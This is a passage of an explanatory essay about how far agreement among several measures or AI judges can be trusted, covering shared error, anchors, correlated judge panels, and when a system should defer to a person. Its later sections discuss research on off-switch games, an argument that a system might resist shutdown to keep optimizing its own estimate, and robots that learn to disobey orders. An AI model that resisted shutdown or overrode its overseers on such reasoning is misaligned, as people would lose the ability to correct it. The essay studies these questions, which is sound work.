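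Agreement never triggers the alarm. If all the graders give identical answers, those answers could all be correct, so logic alone can't show that any grader is wrong. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, call an earlier version "not foolproof" because it doesn't go off when all the graders fail in the same way. They compare it to a smoke detector, which can't identify the cause of a fire or put it out. They advise using enough graders that a few are more likely to fail than all of them at once, but extra graders help only if they tend to fail separately.

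### What agreement is worth

Agreement can be good evidence that an answer is right, though it isn't proof, and *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when it is good evidence. Answers can agree strongly and be wrong only if a single wrong answer attracts most of them. If the errors always divide evenly among three wrong answers, none of those can have more than a third of the total, so any answer with a larger share is right. If all the errors fall on one answer, no level of agreement guarantees correctness. In the paper's data, errors were fairly concentrated, and the share needed for a guarantee was typically between 67% and 75%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term "shared-error floor" for the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer, an error that no agreement signal can detect.

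A disagreement check catches fewer proxy failures when the measures share an error. Suppose, for illustration, that one option in ten is a proxy failure and the measures agree on 90% of the other options. If separate errors cause most of the failures, the measures might agree on only 5% of them. An option they agree on would then have a 0.6% chance of being a proxy failure, down from 10%. If a shared error causes most of the failures and the measures agree on 60% of them, the chance falls only to 6.9%. To estimate how much agreement lowers the chance, the designer has to know how often the measures fail together.

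### Shared and separate error

Afrin and Shihab's algebra makes the difference exact. For measure number *j*, write

reading *j* = target + shared error + separate error *j*.

The shared error is the same for every measure of a given option but can differ between options. We assume that all the errors average zero and are independent of one another, and that there are no offsets like the one in the funeral example.

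Averaging *J* measures leaves the target and the shared error untouched and averages the separate errors. The mean's error therefore has this variance:

variance of the mean's error = variance of shared error + (variance of separate error) / *J*.

More measures reduce the second term and do nothing to the first.

To get the disagreement, subtract the mean from each reading. The target and the shared error appear in both, so they cancel and leave only a separate error minus the average of the separate errors. Because that average includes the measure's own error, the expected squared distance is slightly smaller than the full variance:

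expected squared spread = (*J* − 1) / *J* × variance of separate error.

Now give each measure a total error variance of 1. The correlation between any two measures' errors then equals the variance of the shared error, and the variance of the separate error is 1 minus the correlation. With four measures, the formulas give:

| Correlation between errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected squared spread |
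|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the correlation between errors rises from 0 to 0.9, disagreement (the expected squared spread) falls tenfold, while the variance of the mean's error almost quadruples. At 0.9, the average of four measures is hardly more reliable than one measure. Disagreement and the variance of the mean's error always add up to 1, the error variance of a single measure, so when one falls, the other rises by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab's general formula also covers negative correlations. At a correlation of −1/3, the errors of four measures cancel exactly, so the mean has no error even though disagreement is at its maximum of 1.

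Low disagreement sometimes means that the measures are good, but the same level of disagreement can occur when their average is nearly useless. If there is no shared error and each measure has a separate error variance of only 0.1, the expected squared spread is 0.075, the same as in the table's third row. The variance of the mean's error, however, is 0.025 instead of 0.925.

Disagreement can also fail to show which individual options have less reliable scores. If the measures' errors are normally distributed and every measure has the same error variance for every option, the spread of the scores is statistically independent of the error in their mean. A system would then have no reason to trust the mean more for an option with a spread of 0.1 than for one with a spread of 1.5. A disagreement check therefore needs error sizes to vary between options, so that an unusual option throws one measure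 off much further than the rest and pulls the mean with it. Compulsive use fits that description, but whether most proxy failures do is an empirical question.

### Why the scores cannot reveal shared error

Afrin and Shihab give a short proof that no analysis of the scores, including measuring their spread, can detect shared error.

1. Start with any explanation of the scores, in which each reading is the target plus the shared error plus a separate error.
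2. Choose any amount *h*, which can differ from option to option. Add *h* to the target and subtract it from the shared error.
3. Each reading is now (target + *h*) + (shared error − *h*) + separate error. The two *h*s cancel, so every reading is the same as before.
4. Any quantity that a system computes from the readings is therefore also the same, including the mean, the spread, the correlations and the rankings.

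The two explanations imply different levels of well-being, and no calculation on the scores can show which is correct. Afrin and Shihab also require *h* to average zero across options so that the shared error still averages zero, but this doesn't affect the argument.

In the drug example, all four measures read 3. The drug's true effect could be −1, with a shared error of 4, or the drug could be very beneficial, with a true effect of 3 and no error. The dispute over the experience machine has the same form. If someone in the machine scores 3 on every measure, a hedonist attributes the whole score to well-being, while an objective-list theorist attributes part of it to shared error.

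Adding measures doesn't help, because *h* cancels however many there are. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help either. Correlations are no more informative. If the target and the shared error vary independently, the covariance between two measures is the variance of the target plus the variance of the shared error. We can estimate that sum from the data, but not its two parts, so two measures that always rise and fall together may be tracking well-being or just sharing an error.

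Afrin and Shihab leave two solutions: making assumptions about the errors or using evidence from outside the set of measures. If a designer knew that the shared error never exceeds 0.5, a drug that scored 3 on every measure with no separate error must have a true effect of at least 2.5. In the example, that assumption is false, and the designer couldn't tell from the scores.

### What an anchor adds

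An anchor is evidence about the target from outside the measures being compared. Suppose a doctor examines people a month after they take the drug and, on the same scale, puts its effect at −1. The mean of the measures is 3, which is 4 points higher, so the measures can be accurate only if the doctor is wrong. The designer needs examinations for only a sample of the options to estimate how large the shared error tends to be. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) takes a similar approach with AI judges. It gives less weight to agreement between judges whose errors correlate, and uses a small trusted set to choose between filters of this kind and a plain majority vote.

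The designer needs an independent reason to trust the anchor. Corrada-Emmanuel points out that his alarm treats a proposed answer key as one more test taker. If the key conflicts with two graders who agree, we can't tell by logic alone whether the key or the graders are wrong.

Even an honest anchor can mislead if it is noisy. The designer estimates the measures' errors by subtracting the anchor's reading from each measure, so any error in the anchor appears in all the differences, just as an error shared by the measures would. The spread among the measures doesn't change, but the apparent variance of the mean's error rises by the variance of the anchor's noise. Afrin and Shihab simulated this with four measures whose errors had a correlation of 0.5, where the true variance of the mean's error is 0.625. The estimate was 0.621 with a perfect anchor and 1.626 with anchor noise of variance 1,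 so a designer using the noisy anchor would have thought the measures much worse than they were.

A second anchor can correct this if its errors are independent of the first anchor's and of the measures'. The designer computes the mean's apparent error against each anchor, multiplies the two results for each option, and averages the products. The anchors' independent errors cancel on average, leaving the true variance. In the simulation, this estimate stayed between 0.621 and 0.623 at every noise level.

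Independent anchors are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab recommend using two that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact check of the answer and a separate AI judge. They also compared two reward models (AI models trained to score answers roughly as people would) from different model families. The two models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts. On the open-ended prompts, these anchors tended to rank answers in opposite orders, so by the argument at the start of this section, at least one of them was a poor guide to quality. Judging whether a life is going well is more like responding to those prompts than solving a maths problem.

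An anchor can also share the measures' error, which causes the opposite mistake. If the doctor relies partly on what drug users report, half of the shared error might enter the examination. The doctor would then put the drug's effect at +1 instead of −1, and the gap between the measures and the anchor would shrink from 4 to 2.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation*, simulated two anchors and defined an anchor's contamination as the correlation between its error and the error that the judges share. The second anchor's true contamination was 0.5. A standard method that treats the first anchor as fully trustworthy estimated 0.502 when the first anchor was trustworthy, but −0.002 when the first anchor's own contamination was 0.6, which made the second anchor look uncontaminated.

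Sunkavalli's alternative doesn't require a clean anchor. It assumes that one shared error affects all the measures equally and that each anchor picks up some fraction of it. Let *K* be the covariance between two measures, *P* the covariance between the two anchors, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ the covariances between the measures and each anchor. Each of these contains the variance of the target, *x*, plus a contribution from the shared error. Subtracting *x* leaves only the contributions, and they satisfy

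(*K* − *x*)(*P* − *x*) = (*M*₁ − *x*)(*M*₂ − *x*),

because each side equals the variance of the shared error squared, times both anchors' fractions. Solving for *x* gives

*x* = (*KP* − *M*₁*M*₂) / (*K* + *P* − *M*₁ − *M*₂).

With invented numbers, if *K* is 1.5, *P* is 1.06, *M*₁ is 1.1 and *M*₂ is 1.3, then *x* is 0.16 / 0.16, or 1. The shared error accounts for the remaining 0.5 of *K*, a split we could not find from the measures alone.

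Sunkavalli traces the idea behind the model to Campbell and Fiske's 1959 work in psychology on separating a trait from the methods used to measure it. His formula has not yet been validly applied to real data. He devised a preliminary test of whether a panel fits the assumptions, and both of the real panels he tried, one of three people rating stories and one of six AI judges from six providers, failed it.

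Rating scales are a further problem for a system that relies on reported mood. Sunkavalli shows that no number of anchors can determine the contamination if all the measures and anchors give only ordered categories, such as a score from 1 to 5. In one example, the same observed correlations fit a contamination of either 0.30 or 0.80. Such measures need at least three anchors with continuous scores.

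Two anchors also can't identify an error that affects every measure and anchor equally. Sunkavalli proves that his formula counts such an error as part of the target, with no warning. If the drug made people seem so well that their doctors and families overrated their well-being as much as the four measures did, every anchor would confirm the score of 3.

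## How often separate measures fail together

Researchers can't tell from scores alone how much error a set of measures shares, but they can work it out when they know the right answers. They have done this for AI judges, reward models and ordinary computer programs. In all of these studies, the shared errors arose without anyone optimizing against the measures. None of the studies used measures of happiness.

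### The effective number of measures

The effective number of measures is how many independent measures would give an average as reliable as that of the correlated set in use. For *n* measures whose errors have equal variance,

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × average correlation),

where the average runs over every pair of measures and the correlation is between their errors. Four measures with an average error correlation of 0.5 give 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 1.6. This matches the earlier result for the same case, where the mean of the four had an error variance of 0.625, since 1 / 0.625 is also 1.6.

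If the average correlation stays the same as measures are added, the effective number of measures cannot exceed 1 divided by that correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2, even with a thousand measures.

The formula comes from the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey samples. As *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out, it gives an exact ratio of variances only when the measures' errors vary equally. It also describes how reliable the measures' average is, not how often they all make the same mistake on the same option, which is when a disagreement check fails. The two are related, but a designer can't calculate one from the other.

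### Nine judges and two effective votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of statements. Each model judged whether the first statement in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct.

Individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the pairs, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The panel's effective number of independent judges was therefore 2.18, and adding more similar judges could raise it only to about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

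Some correlation is unsurprising, because hard questions are hard for everyone. Kohli adjusted for this by grouping the pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed. Grouping explained only 6.8% of the shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten. This adjustment misses pairs that are easy for people but hard for language models, so difficulty may explain more of the shortfall.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs. Multiplying their error rates together gives an expected 0.04 such pairs if the errors were independent. However, a disagreement check misses an error only when the judges also give the same wrong answer, and there were two wrong answers to choose from. Kohli's percentages imply these counts:

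| | Majority wrong | Majority right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 29 | 290 | 319 |
| At least one dissents | 251 | 430 | 681 |

The judges split between the two wrong answers on 22 of the 51 pairs, so a check for disagreement would have flagged them. A trigger that fired on any dissent would have caught 251 of the majority's 280 errors, or 90%, which is better than an effective number of 2.18 might suggest. But it would have fired on two-thirds of all pairs, and most of those alarms would have been false. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas the rate for independent judges would have been about 0.02%.

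Changing the wording of the prompt hardly affected the correlation, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. People seem to err more independently. Kohli estimates an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators. This may be too high, because Kohli drew ten labels at random from each pair's pool of a hundred, which removes any tendency of particular groups of people to make the same mistakes across many pairs.

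### Larger, newer and more mixed panels

The judges in that panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest available. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested newer judges. Its main panel has five small open-weight models (models anyone can download), each with two styles of prompt. The paper also covers frontier models, the most capable ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used a panel of 21 judge configurations.

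| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven model families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models, two prompts each (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
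| 21 configurations (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

The three frontier judges, which come from competing companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The correlation between frontier and open-weight judges was only 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number in the table.

A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better answers. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges' majority, because the weaker models added mistakes as well as independence. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members with an effective number of only 2.6.

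The effective number can rise while a panel gets worse, so a designer who monitors only that number can be falsely reassured. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports an experiment that kept the ten judges' votes fixed but reversed some of the reference labels, choosing pairs where a biased group of judges already favoured what would now be the wrong answer. With a fifth of the labels reversed, the majority was wrong more often, but the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The number rose because the judges outside the biased group no longer moved with those inside it, which the formula treats as independence.

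Asking the same judge repeatedly adds very little information. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among several votes from the same Qwen3 model on one benchmark. At a correlation of 0.95, four votes provide about as much information as 1.04 independent votes. For well-being, the equivalent would be asking someone about their mood in four slightly different ways.

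### Judges that work differently

All of these judges are language models, so a different kind of system might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests this by comparing three language models that reason before answering with Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. All four judged essays, dialogues and chatbot replies against written criteria, with human ratings as the correct answers.

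Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of seven sets of material. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these 84 cases, 242 (96.0%) matched Jev's wrong answer. The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that wrong answer in other cases with the same criterion and correct rating. Results were similar for a second classifier, Perplexity's Decider, with 86.5% matching against an expected 47.9%.

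Some of these errors may be defensible answers. Jev made 72 confident errors on material that several people had rated, and the raters had disagreed with one another on 62 of them. The judges' instructions may also have left out conventions that the raters followed. The Decider's developers labeled part of its training data with a model from the same family as one of the language models, so training could also link the systems. For a disagreement check, why the systems share errors matters less than when they do. The language models repeated Jev's errors most often where Jev was most confident, so the judges' agreement was least informative in those cases, even though it looked strongest there.

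Models from different companies also often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared somewhat more errors. More accurate models also shared more, even when their companies and architectures differed.

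A faulty answer key could produce part of this pattern, because accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong. It is less likely to explain the whole gap, which appears for almost every pair of models, including inaccurate ones. *JuryProbe* (2026) treats some agreement among judges as a reason to consult an anchor. It estimates where a panel is likely to accept the same false claims, then checks the panel's risky approvals against source material.

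### Whether a larger spread means a larger error

A disagreement check also works only if the measures differ more where their average is further from the truth. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this before AI judges were in wide use. They copied one pretrained language model many times, gave each copy a new random final layer and its own sample of the data, and trained every copy to predict which of two summaries people preferred. They used the spread of the copies' predictions to estimate uncertainty.

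To measure each error, they trained another model on all of the human data and treated its predictions as the truth. The rank correlation between spread and error was 0.25 with three copies and peaked at 0.36 with 42. A correlation of 0.36 means the spread explains about 13% of the variation in error. Even that may be an overestimate, because the test could not detect mistakes that the copies shared with the model used as the truth.

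Gleave and Irving also used the spread to decide which summaries people should compare next. After 4,096 comparisons, a model trained on the cases with the largest spread was not significantly more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen cases. They tested small models on a single task. They suspected that the copies were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several models separately.

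*Helping or Herding?* (2023) later supported this explanation, finding that shared pretraining data limits how much reward models differ. Separate pretraining seems to solve only part of the problem. Kohli's judges came from seven families, but the correlation between their disagreement and the majority's correctness was still only −0.34. The two experiments measure different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but disagreement was a real, though rather weak, sign of error in both.

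### Independently written programs

Engineers built disagreement checks long before AI judges existed. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control system ran two programs on separate microprocessors and disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a threshold for long enough. Advocates of such designs assumed that programmers who work separately make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the task with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran every program on one million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

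Six of the programs never failed, and the other 21 each succeeded on more than 99% of the cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on about 127 cases. They did so on 1,255, including two cases where eight programs failed at once. One program from California failed 97 times, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of the same cases. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.2.

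Several students made the same mistakes in geometry and numerical analysis, although they had not copied each other and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. For example, more than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the task had been hardest. One explanation is that the problem itself made anyone who attempted it likely to make mistakes in the same places.

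Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and the researchers defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their conclusion to this one application. Their count includes cases where two programs failed in different ways. Comparing outputs could have detected those cases, so the count overstates how many failures such a comparison would miss.

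Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that separate programs fail independently. If joint failures are rare enough to be acceptable, a feasible number of tests will probably produce none, whether or not the programs are independent.

### Two frozen sensors

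A single event can also disable several instruments that would normally fail separately. On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 on a test flight for XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The aircraft had three sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to AIN's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), French investigators found that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze at altitude.

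*XL AIRWAYS Germany* (2008) recounts that both sensors stopped moving during level flight and stayed fixed until the end. They probably stuck at similar angles, because they froze in similar conditions. If so, their readings would have kept matching as the aircraft slowed and the true angle rose, and any rule that rejects a sensor when two others match would have rejected the one that could still move. *A320, vicinity Perpignan France, 2008* reports that the blocked sensors disabled the aircraft's angle-of-attack protection, so it did not activate when the crew deliberately flew too slowly. The investigators mainly blamed the pilots, who had improvised the test procedures and were too busy to notice the jammed sensors.

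### How far the results carry over to happiness

If the errors of the four happiness measures were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, the four would be equivalent to about 1.8 independent measures. If the correlation were 0.07, as found between frontier and open-weight judges, they would be equivalent to 3.3. The true figure is unknown. Estimating it would require an anchor to compare the measures against, such as careful interviews some months later, for a large sample of people and situations.

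There is reason to expect errors in well-being measures to be less correlated than errors among AI judges. The judges read the same text and learned from overlapping data, while a mood rating depends on memory and language, a facial expression on muscles, a heart rate on the nervous system, and a choice partly on the brain processes behind wanting. In the cocaine experiment, for example, choice changed while reported mood and a bodily signal did not. Comparing measures can detect an error that affects only some of them.

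But such cases show only that separate errors occur, not that shared errors are rare. Four different mechanisms can go wrong together in at least two ways. The first resembles the case of the rinsed sensors. All four measures depend on one person's mood and body, so anything that acts on that person early enough can affect all of them. A few drinks may lift someone's mood, relax their face and body, and make another drink appealing, without leaving them better off.

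Measures can also fail together because some parts of well-being are hard for any of them to detect. This second way doesn't require a common cause in the body, and it resembles the students' geometry. Someone who doesn't know their savings are being stolen may report a good mood, smile, have a calm pulse and keep using the service that is stealing from them. Each measure works as intended, but they all reflect how the person feels and acts now, and the harm comes later. A fifth measure of the same kind, such as tone of voice, would probably agree with the others without adding much evidence about that harm.

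Even a good estimate of the correlation could mislead, because it averages over all the options in the sample. Suppose each measure has a separate error with a variance of 1, and one option in 1,000 also carries the drug's shared error of 4. The average error correlation would be about 0.016, and the effective number of measures would be about 3.8 out of 4. The measures would be almost independent by that standard, but all four would still overrate the drug by about 4.

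## Handing the decision to a person

When the trigger fires, the simplest response is to defer to a person, who might be the user, a relative, a doctor or an employee of the company that runs the system. Deferring helps if the person's decision is enough better than the system's would have been to justify the trouble of asking.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this choice as a game between a robot and a person, both of whom want what is best for the person. The robot has an action planned but doesn't know exactly how good it would be. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, whoever does it.

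Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 | 0.2 |
| Defer to a faultless person | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0 | 0.6 |
| Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Defer to a person who errs 40% of the time | 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 | 0.2 |

A person who never errs blocks the action exactly when it would do harm. Someone who errs 10% of the time blocks a tenth of the good actions and lets through a tenth of the bad ones. If the person errs 40% of the time, deferring is no better than acting. In this example, deferring helps only if the person is wrong less often than the system's best guess. If the system improved until its guess was right 95% of the time, asking someone who errs 10% of the time would make things worse.

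Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a faultless person's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a good and a bad outcome, however confident it is. The robot gains because the person's decision gives it information, so it would gain nothing by waiting if the off switch worked at random.

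The size of the gain depends on how uncertain the robot is. If its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, then

advantage of deferring = variance of the belief × the person's responsiveness − |mean of the belief| × probability of an override.

Responsiveness is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value. An override is a decision against the robot's best guess. If the person never errs and the robot's belief about the action's value is centred on 0.2, the advantage of asking is about 0.31 when the standard deviation is 1, but less than 0.001 when it is 0.1. A tiny error rate or a tiny drawback to asking would outweigh the smaller advantage. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) concludes that a robot has less incentive to let someone switch it off if it is too certain of what they want and knows that they are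 irrational.

Designers can't fix this by making the system less certain than the evidence warrants. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Exaggerating the uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced its usefulness, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes, optimistically, that people err mostly when little is at stake. In the model, someone who errs 10% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1 would err about 1.2% of the time at +2 or −2. That may suit a choice between two lunches, but a reviewer could easily misjudge the invented drug despite the high stakes, because the drug raises every measure.

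Even a rational person with the same goals as the system may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that this alone can give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system knows from a user's medical records that a treatment is safe for them, but the reviewer hasn't read them and would sensibly refuse. The system then gets a better result for everyone by not asking. The paper also finds that basic measures one might expect to help can make the problem worse.

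### Choosing which cases to hand over

In learning to defer, systems are trained to hand a case to a person when the person's expected loss plus the loss from asking is less than the system's expected loss. The off-switch example fits this rule if we measure losses against faultless decisions, which are worth 0.6. Acting immediately loses 0.4, and a person who errs 10% of the time loses 0.1, so asking is better as long as it adds a loss of less than 0.3.

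This isn't the same as deferring wherever the measures disagree most. In the following invented cases, asking costs 0.05.

| Case | Spread | System's expected loss | Person's expected loss | Person's loss plus cost | Defer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsive use, and the reviewer sees only the four scores | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | No |
| A sleeping pill, and the doctor knows the patient's other prescriptions | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Yes |
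| Steady help, and the user decides | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.07 | No |

Compulsive use has the largest spread, but the reviewer has no more information than the system and can only guess. The measures hardly disagree about the sleeping pill, yet the doctor can spot a dangerous drug combination that none of the measures would reveal. A "no" in the last column doesn't mean the system should go ahead. For compulsive use, a more cautious policy or a better-informed reviewer would be better than a guess by the system or the current reviewer.

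Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that when an AI agent is partway through a task, whether intervening now would change the outcome matters more than how likely the agent is to fail. Reviewing an agent that would fail regardless is a poor use of a reviewer's time.

The rule requires estimating both losses, which is hard. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with four models, agents' reported confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number. The designer of a well-being system would need an anchor for a sample of the cases the system decided and a sample of those people decided. Without an anchor, the system would estimate a low expected loss for the drug because it scores well on every measure.

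### Asking what was meant

A system can ask a person for a verdict on one case, such as whether to offer grief support to a particular user tonight. It can also ask for a clarification, such as whether a user who wants to feel better would accept a painful evening if it helped them cope better next month. A clarification can settle many cases, as a single label can in the HappyFaces test.

What to ask, and whom, depends on why the measures disagree. If a heart-rate sensor has come loose, someone should check the sensor, since asking about the user's values won't help. If comfort and long-term benefit conflict, asking how to weigh them in general is more useful than asking for a decision on one case, because the same conflict will come up again. If the company has tuned an app for return visits, the question should go to someone with authority over the app, because the user can't change how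 it works.

Clarifications also concentrate the risk of error, because one answer settles many cases. Suppose 1,000 bereaved users face the same choice, and whoever answers has a 10% chance of being wrong each time. Asking for 1,000 separate verdicts produces about 100 mistakes if the errors are independent. Asking one general question also produces 100 mistakes on average, but the actual number is either 0 or 1,000. A designer should therefore put general questions to several people and test the answers on individual cases before relying on them.

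A person's verdict can also reveal what they meant. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about AI systems that learn what people want, describes a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. The robot should infer that she doesn't want the children at the park today. But her verdict doesn't show whether she objects to fires, to this park or to outings in general, so the robot may still need to ask.

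### An agent that consults a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealized agent that decides for itself when to defer. It has a mentor, who can be a human or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, it does the following:

1. It updates the probability of each of its models of how the world works.
2. It collects the most probable models until together they cover more than a set share of the probability, such as 95%.
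3. It values each plan by the collected model that predicts the least reward, and finds the plan with the highest worst-case value.
4. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and estimates how well the mentor would do.
5. If the mentor's estimated value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case value is zero, it lets the mentor choose the action. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

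Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. They also prove that, if the share in step 2 is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that hasn't happened before. The proof uses a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. Past experience can't rule this model out, because the event has never happened. While the model stays in the collection, any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another plan or lets the mentor decide.

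This agent could avoid the drug even though a disagreement check would approve it. If nobody had ever taken the drug, a sufficiently pessimistic agent would let the mentor decide whether to give the first dose, even if every measure predicted a score of 3. It would be just as cautious about a new, harmless therapy.

The guarantee holds only if the agent's list of models includes the true one and its list of mentor models includes the mentor's actual policy. The event must also be simple enough, in computing terms, for the agent's models to detect it. The mentor must avoid causing the event, because the guarantee covers only first occurrences. If the mentor prescribes the drug once, the agent may prescribe it afterwards. The full agent would take far too much computation to build, though Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will preserve some of its caution.

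Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to choose actions, not judge the agent's plans. They point out that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if we would trust the mentor never to stumble into it. A well-being system could borrow this idea by asking a counsellor what they would do for a user before showing the counsellor its own proposal.

### When a system no longer needs to ask

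In Cohen and Hutter's design, the probability that the agent consults the mentor falls to zero over time. This is efficient if the agent has learned the right things, but dangerous if it has settled on a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has made this objection to any plan that relies on uncertainty to keep a system deferring to people. He calls it the problem of fully updated deference.

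Suppose a system believes well-being is pleasant feeling, achievement or close relationships, each with probability one-third. In this example, with invented values, if the system picks one and optimizes it, it scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong, an average of 0.33. If it lets people switch it off, they pursue what is good for them less efficiently, which is worth 0.6 in every case. Of these two options, allowing the shutdown is better. But the system could instead resist the shutdown, study people until it knows which of the three is right, and then optimize that for a value close to 1. If well-being is something else, this plan could be terrible for people, but the system would still rate it highest.

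In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, Yudkowsky argues that the system will stop investigating before it is certain if it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. Because it can foresee that point, it has a reason to resist shutdown even before reaching it.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) modelled a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes chooses badly. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person cares about, then takes the action that is best by that estimate. The best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows an order only when the order is optimal.

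A robot that sometimes disobeys is better than one that always obeys only if its model covers what the person cares about. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots that were missing some of them obeyed less than they should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the right model and still outperformed the obedient robot. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards a more complex model.

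They also propose a way to detect missing features. One common estimation method picks the preferences that make the person's orders most likely. After a single order, a robot using this method should agree with the order unless no possible preferences could justify it. So the robot obeys unconditionally for a trial period and checks how often its estimate from each order alone would have led it to the same action. If the actions often differ, its model probably lacks a feature, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, a robot with a ten-order trial did better than the standard one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

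The same idea would help with the drug. Suppose a doctor repeatedly orders steady help instead. The drug scores higher on all four measures, so no set of positive weights can explain the doctor's choice. A system that relied only on its measures would treat the choice as a mistake, but with the test it would treat the choice as a sign that the measures were probably missing something.

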